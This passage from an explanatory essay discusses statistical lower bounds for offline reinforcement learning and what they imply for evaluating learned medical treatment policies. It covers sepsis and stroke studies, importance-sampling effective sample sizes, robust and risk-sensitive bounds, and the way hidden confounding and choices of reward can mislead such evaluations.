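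The largest mismatch between the tabular lower bounds and language models is that the bounds grow with $A$, the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a bound proportional to $A$ would rule out learning from any dataset. Preference tuning works in practice because similar responses have similar rewards and because pretraining has taught the model a lot about what people like, and the tabular bounds assume neither. Theorems for general reward classes replace the counts of prompts and responses with the logarithm of the size of the class, but nobody knows the effective size of that class for a particular language model.

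## What can a lower bound say about trusting a particular policy?

A lower bound limits what a learning method can guarantee from a given amount and kind of data. It does not imply that a particular policy is bad. For example, a hospital could choose between two treatment rules by tossing a coin and happen to get the better one. Its error would be zero, even if the hospital could never tell from its records which rule was better.

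The two-point argument also bounds how often data can confirm that a good policy is good. In the earlier example, the data contain 100 records of action 1, whose mean reward is 0.5 in $M_0$ and 0.6 in $M_1$, while action 2 is known to have mean reward 0.55. Suppose current practice is action 2, and a regulator wants a test for switching to action 1 that wrongly approves the switch in $M_0$ at most 5% of the time. Any such test approves the switch in $M_1$ with probability at most $0.05+\mathrm{TV}=0.43$, and the best one does so only 26% of the time. The switch will therefore usually fail the test even when action 1 is better, so failing is only weak evidence against switching.

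### A sepsis policy scored in a simulator

For the sepsis study, Chen, Jiao and colleagues trained four methods on the records of 5,000 patients, or about 85,000 transitions, with three random seeds. In the simulator, their own method scored −5.33, better than the doctors' −5.59, but the other three did worse than the doctors, scoring −5.88, −5.92 and −6.69.

The paper's lower bound is little help in judging the difference of 0.26. With 11 state dimensions and smoothness 2, the bound is proportional to $n^{-2/15}$, which is 0.22 for 85,000 transitions. But the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor, and nobody has measured how smooth the true problem is. The theorem also assumes that the data are spread evenly over the actions, which is unlikely when doctors choose them.

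The simulator is a bigger problem because it is itself estimated from records. Two instances that produce the same records also produce the same simulator and the same scores, even if the doctors are better in one of them. The researchers ran 50 simulated courses of treatment from the starting states of patients outside the training set. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how the policy performs in the simulator, but not of how it performs on real patients. Similarly, the three seeds show how much the result varies when training is repeated on one dataset, but not how much it would vary with other patients' records.

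### One decision for a small group of patients

We can calculate a lower bound for a single decision if we assume a few figures, which here are illustrative and do not come from the study. Suppose that 1% of the 85,000 transitions belong to patients with a particular combination of symptoms, and that 5% of those transitions include a particular treatment. That leaves about 43 records. Suppose also that the outcome after this treatment is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.

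The average of 43 outcomes has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{43}=0.305$. Consider two instances in which the treatment's mean outcome for this group differs by that amount, with everything else the same. The total variation distance is again 0.383, so every method has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{0.305\times(1-0.383)}{2}\approx0.09$$

on one of the two instances. Simply averaging the 43 outcomes gives an expected error of 0.24.

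How much this matters depends on the size of the treatment's effect. If the treatment changes the outcome by a full point compared with usual care, comparing the two averages identifies the better option about 99.9% of the time. If it changes the outcome by only 0.1, the comparison is wrong 37% of the time, though each mistake then does little harm.

Errors partly cancel in a policy's overall score. If the policy recommended a similarly rare treatment in 100 groups of this size, the standard error of its average outcome would be only 0.03, but the advice for each group would still depend on 43 records. At 17 transitions per patient, those records might come from only three patients, and outcomes from the same patient are unlikely to be independent.

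### How many patients count towards an evaluation

Many medical studies evaluate a policy without a simulator, using importance sampling. Each patient receives a weight $w_i$, the product over all steps of the policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability of it. The patients whose treatment agrees with the policy then stand in for those whom the policy would treat. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measure how many patients contribute by the effective sample size,

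$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which estimates the earlier $n/(1+\chi^2)$, but with ratios for whole treatment histories.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined a learned sepsis policy using 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 of them had a non-zero weight, and the effective sample size from the formula can't exceed that count. The patients with non-zero weights weren't typical, since they stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals on average, compared with 13 in the whole dataset. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

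This selection can make a dangerous policy look good. In one of their comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. The developers of the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis policy, acknowledged a related limit in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They wrote that importance sampling supports little inference where their policy and the doctors disagree, whichever of them acted better.

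Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an even smaller share in a Korean stroke registry, where the effective sample size for a learned drug policy was about 94 out of 44,894 patients. By contrast, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Its policies make recommendations only where similar patients appear to have several reasonable options. This restriction makes the policies easier to evaluate, but it prevents the method from discovering a treatment that doctors rarely tried.

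In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose doses and a separate value model to choose among them. They estimated a gain over doctors of 0.214, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. They note that when importance ratios are multiplied over a whole stay, the weight can become concentrated on a few patients.

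| Policy | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned policy | 25 of 3,855 (non-zero weights) | 0.6% |
| Gottesman and colleagues, doctors' most common action | 167 of 3,855 (non-zero weights) | 4.3% |
| Rhee, learned policy | 94 of 44,894 | 0.2% |
| Hypotension policies | 705–785 of 1,000 | 71–79% |

A low effective sample size limits methods that compare whole treatment histories, but it does not prove that every method of evaluation must fail. If the process is Markov, a method can instead use occupancy ratios, which are much smaller. A method can also fit a model of the outcomes, as Pei and colleagues did. Their estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it combines a fitted value model with a weighted correction for the model's errors. If a few patients carry most of the weight, the correction contains little information and the estimate depends mainly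 on the model.

A second method, which fits the policy's Q-function directly, agreed with their estimate. This makes some errors less likely, but both methods use the same records and assume that those records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating such agreement only as a diagnostic. The same caution applies to confidence intervals. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow interval above the value of current practice supports safe deployment, while a wide one means that the data can't support confident claims. The advice about wide intervals seems right, but a narrow interval can still miss the policy's true value if an assumption behind it is false.

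Researchers can also raise the effective sample size by changing what they evaluate. Sun and Tang evaluate a mixture of 90% learned policy and 10% estimated doctors' behaviour, so a single disagreement no longer reduces a patient's weight to zero. They also cap the weights, at about 1,400 for a 20-step treatment. Both changes make the estimate more stable, but the mixture differs from a policy that always follows the learned recommendation, and the cap introduces bias.

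### Planning for a changed environment

The earlier bounds assume that the policy will face the same transition probabilities that produced the data. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, instead score a policy by its value in the worst environment within a KL divergence of $\sigma$ from the original, for every state-action pair. For problems with $H$ steps, the required number of transitions is at least of order

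$$\frac{SC_{\mathrm{rob}}H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for small }\sigma,\qquad \frac{SC_{\mathrm{rob}}H^3}{P_{\min}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for large }\sigma.$$

Here $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy, and $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is a version of $C^*$ that also takes the worst case over the allowed environments. "Small" means at most $1/(20H)$, and "large" means between $\ln(1/P_{\min})-6$ and $\ln(1/P_{\min})-5$.

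Making an outcome of probability $P_{\min}$ certain takes a divergence of $\ln(1/P_{\min})$, so a large $\sigma$ allows rare events to become far more common. The learner then has to know their original probabilities accurately, which takes many records. But planning for larger changes doesn't always need more data. With $H=6{,}000$, $P_{\min}=1/H$ and the same $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$, the bound for large $\sigma$ is about 7 to 14 times lower than the bound for small $\sigma$. With $P_{\min}=1/H^2$, it is about 40 times higher. (The theorem requires at least 5,962 steps, so it doesn't cover a treatment with 17.)

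The result also depends on how one measures a change in the environment. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player games and uses total variation distance. Its lower bound on the data needed stays the same up to a distance $\sigma$ of about $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and then falls in proportion to $1/\sigma$. With 20 steps and a distance of 0.5, the bound is about a tenth of what it is at small distances. This may be because a policy has less influence over the future when the environment can divert the process at every step. The smaller data requirement is for finding the best robust policy, whose guaranteed value may be low.

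### Caring about the worst outcomes

A hospital may care more about its worst outcomes than about the average. One way to express this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among, say, the worst 10% of cases. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove a lower bound for a family of goals that includes CVaR. With $K$ recorded trajectories, the loss is at least of order

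$$\big[u(\rho H-b)-u(-b)\big]\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{K}},$$

where $u$ is a utility function that describes the attitude to risk, $\rho$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and $b$ is the value that maximises the risk criterion in the proof's example.

For CVaR, the bracket is zero unless the chosen share of worst cases exceeds $1-1/(2H)$, which is 97% for 17 steps. In the example behind the proof, a reward arrives with probability of only about $1/(2H)$, so the worst 10% of cases contain no reward, and the bound is true but uninformative. The paper also mentions a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon for another risk measure, but that factor comes from a risk-seeking utility function, which the paper's own definition excludes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that caution about risk requires more data.

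A simpler example shows that it can. Suppose a complication lowers the outcome by one point and follows the usual treatment 5% of the time. A new treatment has a complication rate of either $5\%+\delta$ or $5\%-\delta$. With $n$ records of the new treatment, the standard error of its complication rate is about $0.22/\sqrt n$, so a $\delta$ of that size can be too small to detect. Choosing the wrong treatment lowers the average outcome by $\delta$. Complications are ten times as common among the worst 10% of cases as they are overall, so the loss there is $10\delta$. Reducing this risk-averse loss to the same level as the average loss takes 100 times as many records. A fairer comparison uses the complication rate that makes the problem hardest for the average outcome, which is 50%. The risk-averse goal then needs about 19 times as many records.

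### Errors that the bounds leave out

A method could reach the lower bound and still recommend harmful treatment, because the bounds take the reward as given. In the sepsis study, the reward is based on the next organ-failure score and $\gamma$ is 0.7. A reward 24 hours later counts for 12% of an immediate one, and one three days later for 0.2%. If extra fluid improves the next few scores but damages organs later in the week, a policy could have zero loss under this reward and still harm patients.

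Unrecorded factors that influence treatment can produce errors larger than any sampling error above. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill in a way the records don't show. Without treatment, severe cases have an average outcome of −8 and mild cases −4, and treatment improves both by 1. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The average outcome is then −6.2 for treated patients and −4.8 for untreated ones, so the treatment appears to worsen outcomes by 1.4 even though it improves every patient's outcome by 1.

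The same records could come from a world with no hidden severity in which the treatment does cause that harm. The data distributions in the two worlds have a total variation distance of zero, but the treatment effects differ by 2.4, so any estimate of the effect has an error of at least 1.2 in one of them, however many records it uses. The usual bounds leave this error out only because they exclude hidden causes from the class of problems. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can verify that there are no hidden causes, so researchers need medical knowledge to justify that assumption.

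In Rhee's stroke study, the learned policy seemed to beat doctors by 0.0133, with a p-value of 0.001, when the outcome was disability after one year. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the value predicted from information recorded before treatment, and the estimated advantage fell to −0.0004.

Rhee attributes the fall to a reward that reflects how ill patients were at the start, but that can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting a number fixed before treatment changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the true advantage of one policy over another unchanged. The original estimate probably contained some other kind of error. The predictions used 743 features and the policy's state only 421, so the subtraction may have removed differences between patients that the state omitted. The value model may also have fitted the patients' prognosis poorly.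 In either case, 0.0133 was not good evidence of better treatment.

The E-value, a common sensitivity check, would not have revealed this. It measures how strong an unrecorded cause must be to explain a result, and here it was 11.4, which is normally reassuring. Rhee's version uses the estimate divided by its standard error, so it can rise with the number of patients even if the effect stays the same size.

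The choice of states and actions can matter as much as the data. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies matched the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. The researchers also found that a program recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did when it was the only treatment available, but not when other treatments were available too.

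### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Offline methods can work well on problems that are easier than the worst case. Chen, Jiao and colleagues also tested their method on two simulated control tasks, using 200 episodes of random actions as data. In Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright, their policy scored −177 and the other methods scored between −206 and −232. In Swimmer, where the task is to move a jointed body through fluid, their policy scored 72 and the others scored between 31 and 39. The simulator is the actual task in both cases, so these scores don't have the main weakness of the sepsis scores.

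This is weak evidence that offline learning does better than the bounds suggest. Random actions provide unusually broad coverage, and the researchers didn't calculate an error floor for either task. Good results usually mean that the problem has helpful features, such as large action gaps or little noise, that the worst problem in the class lacks. In the earlier two-state family, some problems needed 10,000 times as much data as others with the same horizon, so success on one problem is little reason to expect success on another.

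These calculations may be most useful for deciding what data to collect. Suppose doctors are unsure whether the treatment helps the group with 43 treated records, and the treatment is assigned by coin flip in the group's next 850 records. About 425 of those records would show the treatment, and the standard error of its average outcome, using the new records alone, would be about 0.10 instead of 0.31. Random assignment would also keep hidden severity from biasing the comparison. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports new data from a proof-of-concept trial, as well as a retrospective evaluation of its policy that used importance weights and effective sample sizes.
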